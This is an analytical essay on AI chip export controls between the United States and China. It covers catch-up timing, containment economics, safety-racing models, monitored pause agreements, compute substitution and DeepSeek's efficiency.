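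When the frontier moves tenfold a year, a tenfold advantage in compute is worth only about a year, which critics sometimes overlook. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) observes that the United States had about ten times China's AI computing infrastructure and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, against $9.3 billion in China, yet had no durable lead in capability. If China trails by six months, the remaining gap in effective compute is about 3.2-fold, and China has made up the other 3.2-fold. Better methods, concentrating its chips on a few models, distillation or smuggling could each account for part of what it made up. Compute still mattered in this example, although its effect looks small when measured in months.

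Denial delays a follower in reaching a given capability but does not prevent it, as long as the follower's effective compute keeps growing. Effective compute can grow even if its stock of chips does not. Suppose the leader starts with ten times the follower's compute and denial then freezes the follower's stock of chips, while methods continue to spread and efficiency doubles every eight months for both sides. The follower reaches the leader's starting level of effective compute after 2.2 years.

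The follower still falls steadily further behind the leader's best. If the leader's effective compute grows almost twelvefold a year, from both new chips and new methods, the follower reaches the leader's one-year level 3.6 years after the leader does, and the leader's two-year level 4.9 years after. Slowing the follower's growth therefore helps the leader more over time than cutting the follower's stock of compute once. The example probably understates the follower's delay, because the methods that gave the largest gains in the past worked best for developers with a lot of compute.

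### When the follower regains its old share

So far the follower has had no new source of chips. The timing argument depends on the possibility that denial gives it one. Suppose that before denial the follower has half as much compute as the leader and would have stayed there. Denial cuts it to a tenth. The follower then builds its own industry, and its supply relative to the leader's grows by 0.4 a year in logarithms, or about 49 percent. It regains one half after

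ln(5) / 0.4 = 4.0 years

and draws level after 5.8 years. Denial helps the leader before the four-year mark and hurts it afterwards.

| Yearly growth of the follower's relative supply | Regains one half | Draws level |
|---|---|---|
| 22 percent (0.2) | 8.0 years | 11.5 years |
| 49 percent (0.4) | 4.0 years | 5.8 years |
| 123 percent (0.8) | 2.0 years | 2.9 years |

These dates help explain why Thompson prefers to control equipment. Banning finished chips lowers the follower's starting share, while banning equipment slows its recovery, and halving the speed of recovery doubles the time the leader has. ICLE cites an estimate that the Chinese foundry SMIC was making only "low tens of thousands" of its most advanced wafers a month, though it had planned for hundreds of thousands. But if the leader sells chips freely, the follower keeps its half share in the meantime, which a government that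 expects the decisive period within two years would not accept.

Growing 49 percent a year relative to the leader is also much harder than it sounds, because the leader is growing too. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in early 2026, Patel estimated that OpenAI had ended 2025 with about two gigawatts of computing capacity and would have ten by the end of 2027, which is growth of about 2.2-fold a year. To gain 49 percent a year on OpenAI, a Chinese developer would have to expand 3.3-fold a year, and faster still if its chips improved more slowly than OpenAI's. Patel said that Chinese laboratories were expanding nowhere near as fast as American ones. If he is right, the follower's relative supply was shrinking, and the date at which denial starts to hurt the leader was getting later. Leakage makes the follower's true supply hard to know. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags* that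 more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China.

Patel was more optimistic about China's longer-term prospects. He was sure that by 2030 it would be able to make its own deep ultraviolet lithography machines, the older type it now buys from ASML. He guessed that it would make about 100 a year, which he called "a shot in the dark". He expected China to have only a few working extreme ultraviolet machines, the more advanced type, by 2030. ASML took five to seven years to go from a working machine to mass production. If Chinese engineers took as long, they would reach mass production between 2035 and 2037.

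Other parts of the industry are advancing sooner. The Internet Governance Project, an academic research group, cites figures showing that Chinese firms' share of their home market for chipmaking equipment rose from less than 15 percent before the controls to 25 percent in 2024 and 35 percent in 2025. But a factory needs lithography machines as well as etching and deposition machines, so progress in the last two doesn't by itself supply the missing lithography.

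### Against what alternative?

The four-year date depends on the assumption that the follower would have stayed at half the leader's compute without the controls. Many supporters of denial reject this assumption. Sastry and colleagues record the criticism that Washington acted too early and should have kept China dependent on supply chains run by democracies, a criticism that assumes China would have stayed dependent.

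In the example, if the follower's relative supply would have grown by 0.1 a year anyway, denial helps the leader for 5.4 years instead of four. If it would have grown by 0.4 a year anyway, denial delays the follower and never leaves it with a higher relative supply than it would otherwise have had, though the leader still loses sales. The argument that denial backfires therefore depends on evidence that the controls are making Chinese chipmaking improve faster, not just that it is improving.

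Even if analysts agree on what would have happened without denial, nobody knows when the decisive period will come. In the earlier case where the follower would have stayed at half the leader's compute, suppose the decisive period is equally likely to fall in year two or year six. Denial leaves the follower with 22 percent of the leader's compute in year two and 110 percent in year six, instead of 50 percent in both. That makes the follower about 2.2 times worse off at the earlier date and 2.2 times better off at the later one, so the leader's decision depends on whether it thinks the earlier date is more likely and which outcome it cares about more.

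The leader could gain by delaying a cut-off if the follower did not prepare for it. If the leader sold chips until year four and then stopped, an unprepared follower would have only 22 percent in year six. The best time for a cut-off would be a year or two before the decisive period, because companies need time to install chips and train models on them. But a follower that expects the cut-off will prepare for it, as in the two-by-two game. ICLE recommends flexible controls because forecasts of AI progress may be wrong. Flexible controls let the leader respond to news, but they also encourage the follower to prepare.

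*Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, denies that there is a useful window. It argues that if AI develops quickly, it is too late to change who makes the chips, and if AI develops slowly, the winner will be whoever benefits more from using it. After readers objected, the author conceded that export controls on chips, unlike policies on where factories are built, probably would matter. The concession is reasonable because refusing to sell a chip has an effect much sooner than building a factory.

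The Internet Governance Project rejects the idea of a decisive period. It argues that AI has no finish line that gives the winner supreme power, and doubts that a lead of six or nine months in chips would settle a war between the United States and China. If it is right, every year counts, and many bad years for the leader could outweigh a few good ones. A temporary lead could still matter in a crisis.

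Denial might do harm before the follower regains its old share. ICLE notes that if China can't buy TSMC's best chips, it has less to lose from a war that destroys the company's factories in Taiwan. The danger grows if Chinese factories later replace those chips while the United States still depends on Taiwan. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Lambert and Patel pointed out that China would still have strong reasons to avoid such a war, because its economy relies on exports and imported raw materials. Losing access to TSMC removes one of several deterrents, but a war would be so damaging that even a small increase in its likelihood could outweigh the benefit of a few months' lead.

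### Conditions for catching up

What the restricted follower needs depends on which kind of catching up it is after:

- To reach a fixed capability, it needs its effective compute to keep growing. Methods that spread from the leader may be enough.
- To match the leader's best through methods alone, it needs extra improvements that the leader is slow to copy, so that *r*/*d* exceeds *k*.
- To match the leader's best through chips, it needs a supply that grows faster than the leader's for long enough. From a tenth of the leader's compute, relative growth of 49 percent a year takes 5.8 years.
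- To match the leader's scale of use, it needs either the chips or a lasting advantage in how cheaply it runs its models, and the leader can copy that advantage too.

A follower can also combine better methods with more chips. If it has the 1.4-fold efficiency lead that remains after quick copying, it needs only about seven-tenths of the leader's compute to catch up. That shortens the time from 5.8 years to 4.9, though most of the follower's gain still comes from getting more chips.

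These conditions treat compute as a total that can be divided at will, which leaves out the time large AI models lose when data moves between the many chips they run on. Patel compared two generations of Nvidia chips running large Chinese models at a fast 100 tokens, or pieces of words, per second. The newer chips had two or three times the raw speed but performed about 20 times better, largely because of how they were connected. A follower with older or poorly connected chips may therefore be much further behind than their total computing speed suggests. It could also own enough chips to train the largest models but not have enough of them in one place.

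The model also leaves out increasing returns, which could make a compute gap widen by itself. Patel estimated that Anthropic was earning about $20 billion a year using data centres that had cost about $50 billion to build. A company that earns that much can buy more chips, while a Chinese company without chips can't serve the customers whose spending would pay for them. Increasing returns would favour China in the opposite case Patel described, in which American companies spend hundreds of billions on data centres that earn little and China uses the extra years to build its own complete supply chain.

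The value of a delay would change most if AI sped up its own research. In Gan's calibration, the leader takes 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. With the same compute, research is ten times as fast at the end of that path as at the beginning. The leader covers about 4 percent of the distance in the first three months and about half in the last three, so a rival three months behind on the same path would be only halfway there when the leader finished. A delay that hardly matters in an ordinary year could be decisive if it fell in those months. But if the follower had passed the leader in compute by then, the same acceleration would favour the follower.

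## The case for accommodation or agreement

The arguments so far rest on the assumption that the leader gains whenever the follower's AI gets worse. Two lines of research give reasons to doubt this. The first suggests that a leader may gain more income and influence by selling chips to its rival than by withholding them, even if AI is perfectly safe. The second suggests that if careless AI development could ruin both countries, the leader needs the follower to be careful as well as slow, even if chip sales earn nothing.

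### Selling chips to a rival that competes abroad

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *The Great Game*, extend their theory of coercion from one hegemon to two that trade with each other. Each hegemon has an upstream sector that makes an input and a downstream sector that uses both countries' inputs to make a product for the rest of the world. In their main example, the input is American semiconductors, which Chinese firms use to make AI that competes with American AI abroad. Some third countries are allies that can use only one hegemon's product. Others, which they call boundary countries, buy from both.

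The hegemons first set export wedges, which are taxes or subsidies on the inputs they sell each other. Each then offers third countries a contract that lets them keep access to its product if they pay, make a political concession, or agree to buy more or less from the rival. Production and trade come last. Because the wedges come first, each hegemon sets its wedges with the later bargaining in mind.

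As in the theory with a single hegemon, each hegemon can demand at most what a country would lose without that hegemon's product. If the two products are close substitutes, the country would switch to the rival's. A higher price for the rival's product would hurt the country more after a switch than before, so the country is willing to pay more to avoid switching. Containment therefore benefits the hegemon, even though it loses some profitable sales to its rival.

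Two products are separable if using one doesn't change the value of the other. If American and Chinese AI are separable, a country that lost American AI would buy no more Chinese AI than before. A higher Chinese price would then cost that country the same whether or not it had American AI, so raising the price would give the United States no extra power over it. In that case the United States does better to earn what it can from selling chips to China. It may even press third countries to buy more Chinese AI, because Chinese AI uses American chips.

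A stripped-down version of the model puts numbers on this. Let *a* be what the first unit of American AI is worth to a third country after paying for it, and *b* the same for Chinese AI. Each further unit of a product is worth one less, and each unit of one product lowers the value of a unit of the other by *K*. As long as the country buys both, the most Washington can demand is

(*a* − *Kb*)² / (2(1 − *K*²))

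If *K* is zero, *b* drops out. The table sets *a* at 10 and compares *K* = 0 with *K* = 0.5. The value of *b* is 10 if China gets American chips at cost, 6 if it pays a markup of 4 or uses inferior chips of its own, and zero if it has no chips. Each cell is the sum of the markup on chips and the payment Washington can extract from one such country.

| American policy | Separable products | Close substitutes |
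|---|---|---|
| Sells chips at cost | 50 | 17 |
| Sells chips at a high markup | 74 | 38 |
| Denies chips, and China has no others | 50 | 50 |
| Denies chips, and China makes inferior ones | 50 | 33 |

When the products are separable, selling chips at a markup is always better than denying them. When the products are close substitutes, selling at cost is the worst policy and denial is the best, but only while China has no other chips. Once China can make inferior chips, denial earns less than selling at a high price, because both policies make Chinese AI equally unattractive to the third country but denial gives up the markup.

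Accommodation in this theory doesn't mean free trade. In the numerical examples of Clayton and colleagues, the best export tax is positive whether or not the products are substitutes, and substitutability adds a second reason for it. They also find that the hegemon gains more from containment when third countries benefit greatly from its product, and less when they benefit greatly from the rival's. Containment would therefore be less rewarding if a follower's AI became popular abroad.

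Language models look like close substitutes, since a business can often replace an American model with a Chinese one, and this favours containment. If the chips were used for products that American companies hardly offer abroad, it would be better to sell them at a high price, but a seller can't control how a buyer uses a general-purpose chip. The game-theoretic model also counts only profits and payments. A government that fears Chinese weapons has a reason to withhold chips whether or not the products are close substitutes.

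### A narrower gap and less safety

Shared danger changes the value of the gap between the two countries. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model teams that race to build the first very powerful AI and can go faster by skimping on safety. In the version given by Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, and the winner's *s* is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, a safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a safe win by another team is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity.

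Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by *Δ*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake by setting its own safety just below *s* − *Δ*, which gives it an expected payoff of about *s* − *Δ*. Letting the leader win gives it (1 − *e*)*s*. It prefers to overtake whenever *es* is larger than *Δ*, so a leader that wants to stay ahead can be no safer than

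*s* = *Δ* / *e*

up to a maximum of 1. With enmity of 0.5, a gap of 0.4 allows safety of 0.8 and leaves a 20 percent chance of disaster. If the gap narrows to 0.1, the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent.

A wider gap lets the leader be more careful, which by itself favors denial, but enmity matters as much as the gap. If denial doubles the gap from 0.1 to 0.2 and the follower's resentment doubles enmity from 0.4 to 0.8, safety stays at 0.25. In *Racing to the precipice*, the danger also grows with the number of teams and with how much they know about each other's capabilities.

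Bova and colleagues study an agreement that reduces enmity directly. The teams pledge that the winner will give a share of the prize to causes the losers also value. Suppose the gap is 0.2, enmity is 0.8, the pledge is half the prize, and each team regards the donations as 20 percent as bad as a disaster. Their formulas then give an effective enmity of 0.44, and safety rises from 0.25 to 0.45. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.25 to about 0.41 and the follower's from 0.05 to about 0.23. However, a winner with a decisive technology might break its promise, and rival states have no court that could enforce it.

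### Do people who fall behind take more risks?

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested this kind of race on paid volunteers. They recruited 471 people online and based their main analysis on 2,888 decisions by 338 of them. Each participant played a company racing against one other company. In every round, both chose either safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. After five rounds, the game had a 20 percent chance of ending each round, and whoever was ahead when it ended won 100 points.

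Each unsafe choice raised a participant's own risk of a setback, which would wipe out all their earnings if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The results supported neither of the two hypotheses the researchers had registered in advance. Participants chose no more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and a test of their appetite for risk didn't predict their choices.

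The finding in the title comes from exploratory analysis. After a round in which both participants had played safe, each additional step behind was associated with 34 percent higher odds of an unsafe choice in one statistical specification (*p* = 0.048) and 27 percent in another (*p* = 0.113). But among participants who had just played unsafe, those further ahead were somewhat more likely to do so again. The opponent's behaviour predicted unsafe choices better than relative position did. When a participant had just played safe and was roughly level, an unsafe move by the opponent was associated with 83 to 90 percent higher odds of an unsafe reply.

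The experiment is therefore better evidence that people copy a rival's risk-taking than that falling behind makes them reckless. It also provides little direct evidence about a shared catastrophe, because a setback hurt only the person who had taken the risk.

### When rivals slow down by themselves

If each side in a race chooses its level of safety only once, neither can respond to the other. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms adjust their speed continuously. Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. Once the more advanced firm's capability exceeds what safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms can race at top speed, or they can pace, which means keeping level with safety research. Fudenberg and Koh think the model might also apply to the United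 States and China.

A firm's profit grows at a rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at a lower rate *β* with its rival's. Racing adds 1 − *g* more capability a year than pacing. If the yearly risk from racing is a constant *λ*, the outcome depends on two thresholds:

- Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), permanent joint pacing fails, because even racing together pays more than pacing together.
- Between that value and (1 − *g*)*α*, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
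- Above (1 − *g*)*α*, only pacing survives, because a firm would rather slow down for a while even against a rival that never does.

If *α* is 0.2, *β* is 0.1 and *g* is 0.5, the risk thresholds are 5 and 10 percent a year. If safety research speeds up, raising *g* to 0.8, the thresholds fall to 2 and 4 percent, because racing offers less advantage over a pace that is already fast. Faster safety research therefore makes restraint easier to sustain at a given level of danger.

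Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm that can hide its progress for some time can build a lead before its rival reacts. With the same discount rate of 15 percent and risk of 6 percent a year, Fudenberg and Koh's formula implies that pacing holds only if each side learns of the other's progress within about two years. At a risk of 5.5 percent, the limit is about one year. Information has the opposite effect in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, because a team that learns its rival is close can only cut safety and cannot threaten to resume racing if the rival cheats.

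In this model, a leading firm that decides to slow down, or "pace", waits while the follower catches up, and the two then advance together. A government therefore can't get both restraint and a permanent lead from this equilibrium.

### An agreement with a clock

Gan uses the model of copying and catch-up described earlier to examine what a formal pause between the two countries would need. Each country would stop capability research but continue safety research. In Gan's illustrative payoffs, each country gets 2.5 from a mutual pause and 1.0 from a race. If one country secretly advances while the other pauses, it gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. Without inspections, both therefore race.

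Monitoring can change that if the innocent side learns of a breakout in time to restart. Suppose evidence of cheating turns up at a rate *m* a month and the innocent side has *w* months to respond. The monitoring deters a breakout if

*m* ≥ *ξ* / *w*

where *ξ* is the logarithm of (3.2 − 1.0)/(2.5 − 1.0), or 0.38. With 12 months to respond, a 32 percent chance of catching a cheater in time is enough, since the cheater then loses most of what it hoped to gain. But each country will pay for monitoring only up to the 1.5 that it gains from the pause.

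During the pause, neither country's AI advances but their data centres keep growing, so a secret programme that starts later runs faster and leaves the other country less time to respond. In the table, the follower begins six months behind, and racing would give each country a payoff of 1.0.

| Months into the pause | Months a secret programme needs to catch up | Longest average wait for evidence that still deters | Value of the pause after monitoring costs |
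|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 31 months | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 22 months | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 19 months | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 15 months | 0.70 |

Gan's test case is Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for an American-Chinese pause from 2035 to 2040. On the baseline numbers, the agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months, so the pause would break down less than a third of the way through. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling that cost prevents it from starting. A verified promise that both sides will do equal amounts of safety research makes the pause more valuable and extends it to 25.5 months.

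Those dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose without evidence, so they deserve less confidence than the mechanism. They also depend on how dangerous a race is. When Gan instead assumes a 75 percent chance that full-speed development ends in catastrophe, a race is so deadly that neither country would at first believe the other's threat to restart. The agreement then works only from month 6.1, after safety research has made racing survivable, to month 10.4. If the chance is 25 percent, the pause is worth too little to justify the monitoring and ends almost at once.

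Gan also has to assume that a temporary lead is valuable in itself. In the calibration, a follower that broke out at the start and went unanswered for the full 36 months would overtake the frozen leader, but the leader would still finish first after restarting. If only finishing first mattered, the follower would gain nothing decisive by breaking out.

### The stag hunt

Many people treat competition between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. It may instead be a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. Each prefers the stag but will settle for a hare if it doubts the other will cooperate. On this reading, the two states would race because they distrust each other, not because either would gain by racing while the other held back.

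With Gan's payoffs, monitoring can turn one game into the other. The table gives one country's payoff, first without monitoring and then with monitoring that has a 40 percent chance of catching a breakout in time.

| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| **No monitoring: pause** | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| **No monitoring: advance** | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| **With monitoring: pause** | 2.5 | 0.76 |
| **With monitoring: advance** | 2.32 | 1.0 |

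Without monitoring, a country always gets a higher payoff by advancing than by pausing, but with monitoring, it does best by matching its rival's choice. Monitoring lowers the payoff by 1.15 in every outcome, so a successful pause yields 1.35, which is still more than racing without an agreement.

Even then, racing remains an equilibrium. A country should pause only if it believes its rival is at least 57 percent likely to do the same. Chip controls could make that belief harder for Beijing to hold if it reads them as a sign that Washington intends to win. Fudenberg and Koh's middle range has the same structure, since both firms may prefer pacing but neither can bring it about alone.

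The stag-hunt reading fails if either government doesn't think mutual restraint is the best outcome. A leading state that expects to win safely, or a trailing state that thinks the danger is an excuse to keep it behind, would prefer to advance while the other pauses. Whether the stag hunt describes the real contest depends on what the two governments believe about the danger and whether inspectors could find a secret programme.

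### What DeepSeek changes

Some people see DeepSeek's success as an argument for cooperation. If a follower short of chips can stay within months of the leader, the leader can't count on chip denial to give it a decisive lead, so it gains less from racing. Close races are also the most dangerous in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model. Bova and colleagues find that teams gain most from an agreement to share the prize when the competition is most dangerous.

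Yet the same closeness makes a pause harder to keep. The follower in Gan's model needs as long as 12 months to catch up because it relies mostly on copying. If copying supplied only 41 percent of its initial progress, half the share in the main example, the follower would catch up in 7.6 months, and the agreement would last 2.5 months instead of 18.9. If it copied nothing, it would catch up in six months, and no agreement could start at the baseline monitoring cost.

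The case for cooperation therefore depends on how DeepSeek caught up. If it relied mainly on copying American models, a pause by the leader would slow DeepSeek too. If it relied on its own inventions, a secret programme could move quickly, and better methods would let the programme use fewer chips, making it harder for inspectors to detect.

DeepSeek also publishes its methods. In a companion paper on competing laboratories, Gan considers the extreme case where every laboratory publishes its findings immediately. No laboratory can then get ahead, and each bears all the danger its own research creates, so they slow to the pace they would choose together. In Gan's calibration, the race then takes 69 months instead of 18.

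This is compatible with the result that a narrower gap is more dangerous, because the prizes differ. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, a team that wins narrowly still takes everything, whereas instant publication leaves nothing to win. Real publication comes late and leaves some methods secret, so a small lead may still be worth a great deal.

### Does a lead make restraint easier?

Supporters of denial can reply that a country with a comfortable lead has room to slow down, and that chip controls give it something to bargain with. The models support the first claim better than the second.

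In Gan's scenario, a race at full speed has an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. A 12-month pause by the leader alone, spent on safety research, lowers that to 29 percent, close to the 27 percent if both pause for 12 months. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter gives the leader time for a longer pause, which lowers the risk to 24 percent, and halving the rate of copying lowers it to 18 percent. But a mutual pause can last longer, and after 24 months it lowers the risk to 7 percent.

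These figures assume that the danger ends when the first country finishes, for instance because its AI can protect against the other's. If the follower instead continues and runs its own risks, the chance of catastrophe is 99 percent in the race, 94 percent if only the leader pauses, and 79 percent even with the 24-month mutual pause. In that case, a lead helps little unless the leader can also make the follower's AI safer.

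Fudenberg and Koh's model gives the reply less support. If the follower fell further back, waiting would be less attractive to the leader because the two would take longer to draw level. A larger lead makes it easier for the leader to slow down, but it can also make it more tempting to keep racing.

Clayton and colleagues sketch a version of their model in which the two powers bargain before setting export controls. Each gains leverage from a threat that would hurt the other more than itself, and they cite American threats over semiconductors and Chinese threats over rare earths. The threats change how the two powers divide the gains, and neither carries them out once they agree. Each also has a reason to build its own substitutes for what the other supplies, because doing so weakens the other's threat.

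Chips are awkward to trade for a pause in AI, however, because relaxing the controls would give the follower more compute and so speed up any secret programme. In the extreme case where the follower has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind, Gan finds that the follower could catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring a breakout would then take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, which is more than either country would pay for at the baseline cost. If monitoring cost half as much, an agreement could at least start.

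A lead also affects what the follower stands to gain. In Gan's main example, each country would get half the control over the outcome of a race, and the agreement lasts 18.9 months. If the leader would get 55 percent, the follower has less to gain from a pause and more from cheating, and the agreement lasts 10.8 months. At 60 percent it lasts 2.9 months. A lead can therefore prolong an agreement by slowing a breakout, but it can also shorten the agreement by giving the follower less reason to comply. Gan treats the two effects separately, so it remains unclear whether a larger lead would lengthen or shorten an agreement overall.

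## Whether efficiency can replace compute

How long a lead lasts depends partly on whether a follower can make up for missing chips with better methods. Supporters of denial argue that the search for new methods needs chips too, which would make this harder.

### The elasticity of substitution

Economists measure how easily one input can stand in for another with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. It is the percentage by which firms change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 percent. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply it to research compute *K* and the work of researchers *L*. Together these produce research effort *F*:

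*F* = (*γK*^ρ + (1 − *γ*)*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

Here *γ* is the weight on compute. Suppose the two inputs have equal weight and denial cuts the follower's research compute to a quarter.

| Elasticity | Research effort that remains | Researchers needed to restore the old level |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 58% | 2.1 times as many |
| 1 | 50% | 4 times as many |
| 0.5 | 40% | No number is enough |
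| 0 | 25% | No number is enough |

If the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute is high, a country with plenty of engineers can offset most of the lost compute by hiring more researchers. If it is below 1, extra researchers soon run out of chips to test their ideas on, so denial both reduces the follower's compute and slows its progress on more efficient methods.

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek behaved between 2014 and 2024, as computing became much cheaper relative to salaries. Their basic version gives 2.58, which means the two inputs are good substitutes. Their other version counts experiments near the size of the best current models, and these experiments get more expensive as models grow. It gives −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would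 mean that adding one input helps little without adding the other.

So the same 27 observations support opposite conclusions about denial. The second estimate deserves less weight than it may seem to, because Whitfill and Wu had one report of how OpenAI divided its spending between research and training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. The number of large experiments a company could run therefore never changes in their data, and they acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong.

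The elasticity will matter less once AI does most of the research, because AI researchers run on chips too. A follower with a quarter of the leader's chips would then have a quarter of both inputs, and by the formula, its research effort would be a quarter of the leader's whatever *σ* is. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this shift. In that model, better AI does more research per unit of compute and reduces the share of tasks that only humans can do.

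A low elasticity also limits the leader. In Whitfill and Wu's model, AI that improves itself without more chips is unlikely to cause runaway progress if *σ* is below 1, because the AI researchers have to wait for experiments. Supporters of denial who think a shortage of chips severely slows the follower's research should therefore expect the leader's advantage to compound only as fast as it adds chips.

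### What DeepSeek did with the H800

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 the following month. Jin and colleagues note that both relied on the H800, a chip that Nvidia designed for China, with slower connections to comply with the 2022 controls. Nvidia could legally sell it to China until the October 2023 rules.

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, credit V3's performance partly to three methods. A mixture-of-experts design divides the network into many parts and uses only a few of them for each piece of text. Multi-head latent attention compresses the data the model stores about earlier text. Mixed-precision training does some of the arithmetic with fewer digits. For R1, DeepSeek then trained V3 to work through problems at length before answering. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that such reasoning is equivalent to a tenfold increase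 in pre-training compute, although the model then needs more compute each time somebody uses it.

Training V3 took 2.788 million H800 hours. At a rental price of $2 an hour, that comes to $5.6 million, the source of the widely repeated figure of about $6 million. This covers chip time for training one model but leaves out the purchase of the chips, salaries, earlier experiments and the additional training that produced R1. It is therefore reasonable to compare it with the cost of an American training run, but not with an American company's budget.

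V3 appears to have been ahead of the trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released five months earlier, took 30.84 million H100 hours to train and performed no better, which makes V3 about 11 times as efficient. Over five months, the pace Ho and colleagues estimated would have produced only a 1.5-fold gain, and Amodei's guess of fourfold a year would have produced a 1.8-fold gain.

The comparison with Llama favors V3, though, because Meta used the whole network for every piece of text even though the mixture-of-experts design was already public. Sanderson and colleagues estimate from an earlier Google model that this design alone makes training about seven times as efficient. Dividing V3's 11-fold advantage over Llama by 7 leaves 1.6-fold, almost exactly the trend. But Gundlach and colleagues credit the design with only a twofold gain, which would leave V3 more than five times as efficient as Llama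 for other reasons. These estimates place V3 somewhere between the trend and several times ahead of it. Amodei's comparison with Anthropic's own model put it on the trend.

DeepSeek also took most of its methods from others. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* lists 17 innovations in V3, of which DeepSeek developed five. Even that share is probably too high, because companies tend to cite their own work. V3 is good evidence that a follower can combine published methods skilfully on inferior chips, but weaker evidence that scarcity made DeepSeek more inventive than its rivals.

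### Gains that depend on scale

Ho and colleagues' estimate amounts to a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tested the main innovations on small models and could account for less than a hundredfold gain, even after adding generous estimates for methods they did not test. Many of the gains overlapped, so the combined improvement over the older LSTM design was 7.9-fold, compared with the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the individual improvements.

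Most of the missing progress appears only at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to the compute budgets of 2023 and reconstruct a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency, or about 2.1-fold a year, compared with Ho and colleagues' 2.8-fold. By their figures, the gain from the methods they could compare roughly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. If a leader has ten times as many chips as a follower and both adopt such methods, the leader's advantage grows from 10-fold to about 20-fold, measured by the compute the old methods would have needed.

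Sanderson and colleagues found a similar pattern in experiments on two sizes of a small language model. Methods they expected to work at any scale together raised efficiency by up to 3.5-fold. Methods they expected to need scale made the smaller model worse and only matched the baseline in the larger one. Both models were also far smaller than any commercial model. The two teams disagree about the mixture-of-experts design, which Sanderson and colleagues class as dependent on scale and Gundlach and colleagues treat as a constant twofold gain. DeepSeek had enough chips to benefit from the design even if it does depend on scale.

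Scale matters most for a follower whose supply of chips has stopped growing. In the earlier example, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute and no new chips reached the leader's starting level in 2.2 years because its efficiency doubled every eight months. But Gundlach and colleagues suggest that at very small scale, efficiency may have risen only about 20-fold in a decade. At that pace the follower would need 7.7 years. A large Chinese developer operates at a much larger scale, so its delay probably lies between the two figures.

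Any of these rates is also hard to project forward, because measured efficiency gains depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues show that the same series of models can appear to gain 63 percent a year in efficiency when measured against an LSTM and nothing against an ordinary transformer. The 63 percent figure reflects growing compute budgets, so a follower whose budget is not growing should not expect to share in that gain.

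### Whether new methods need large experiments

A follower might still make up for a shortage of computing power with better algorithms, if developing them takes little computing. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation* estimates how much computing researchers used to develop 36 innovations found in DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3. The transformer, the most important of them, was developed on a machine with eight GPUs. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no computing, since they were faster ways to do the same mathematics. A limit of eight H100 chips would have ruled out only about half of the 36.

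However, innovations are requiring more computing power. Among those that used a meaningful amount, the amount grew 2.5-fold a year. If the trend continues, the typical innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s. Large Chinese companies have that many chips, and developers used 10 to 100 times more to train the best models of 2025.

This is fairly strong evidence that denial cannot stop a rival's researchers from having good ideas. It is weaker evidence of how quickly they can find out which ideas work, because the estimates leave out failed experiments and much of the later testing on larger models. The count also gives a minor adjustment the same weight as the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues warn that a method may look useless in small tests and prove valuable only at scale, so a developer short of chips may discard it.

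How much that hurts depends on how well researchers can predict the results of large training runs from small ones. Whitfill and Wu include this skill in their model as a multiplier. If a company uses a third as much compute for research as for training and can learn what it needs from runs a thousandth of full size, it can run about 333 such tests for each AI model it trains. A follower building the same AI model with a quarter of the research compute can run about 83. It could make up the difference by learning to extrapolate from runs a quarter as large, or by waiting to see which methods the leader adopts.

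### Why a falling price does not measure the gap

A cheap Chinese model is weak evidence that China is catching up, because AI prices in general have fallen very fast. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna could do the same for 0.04 cents a question.

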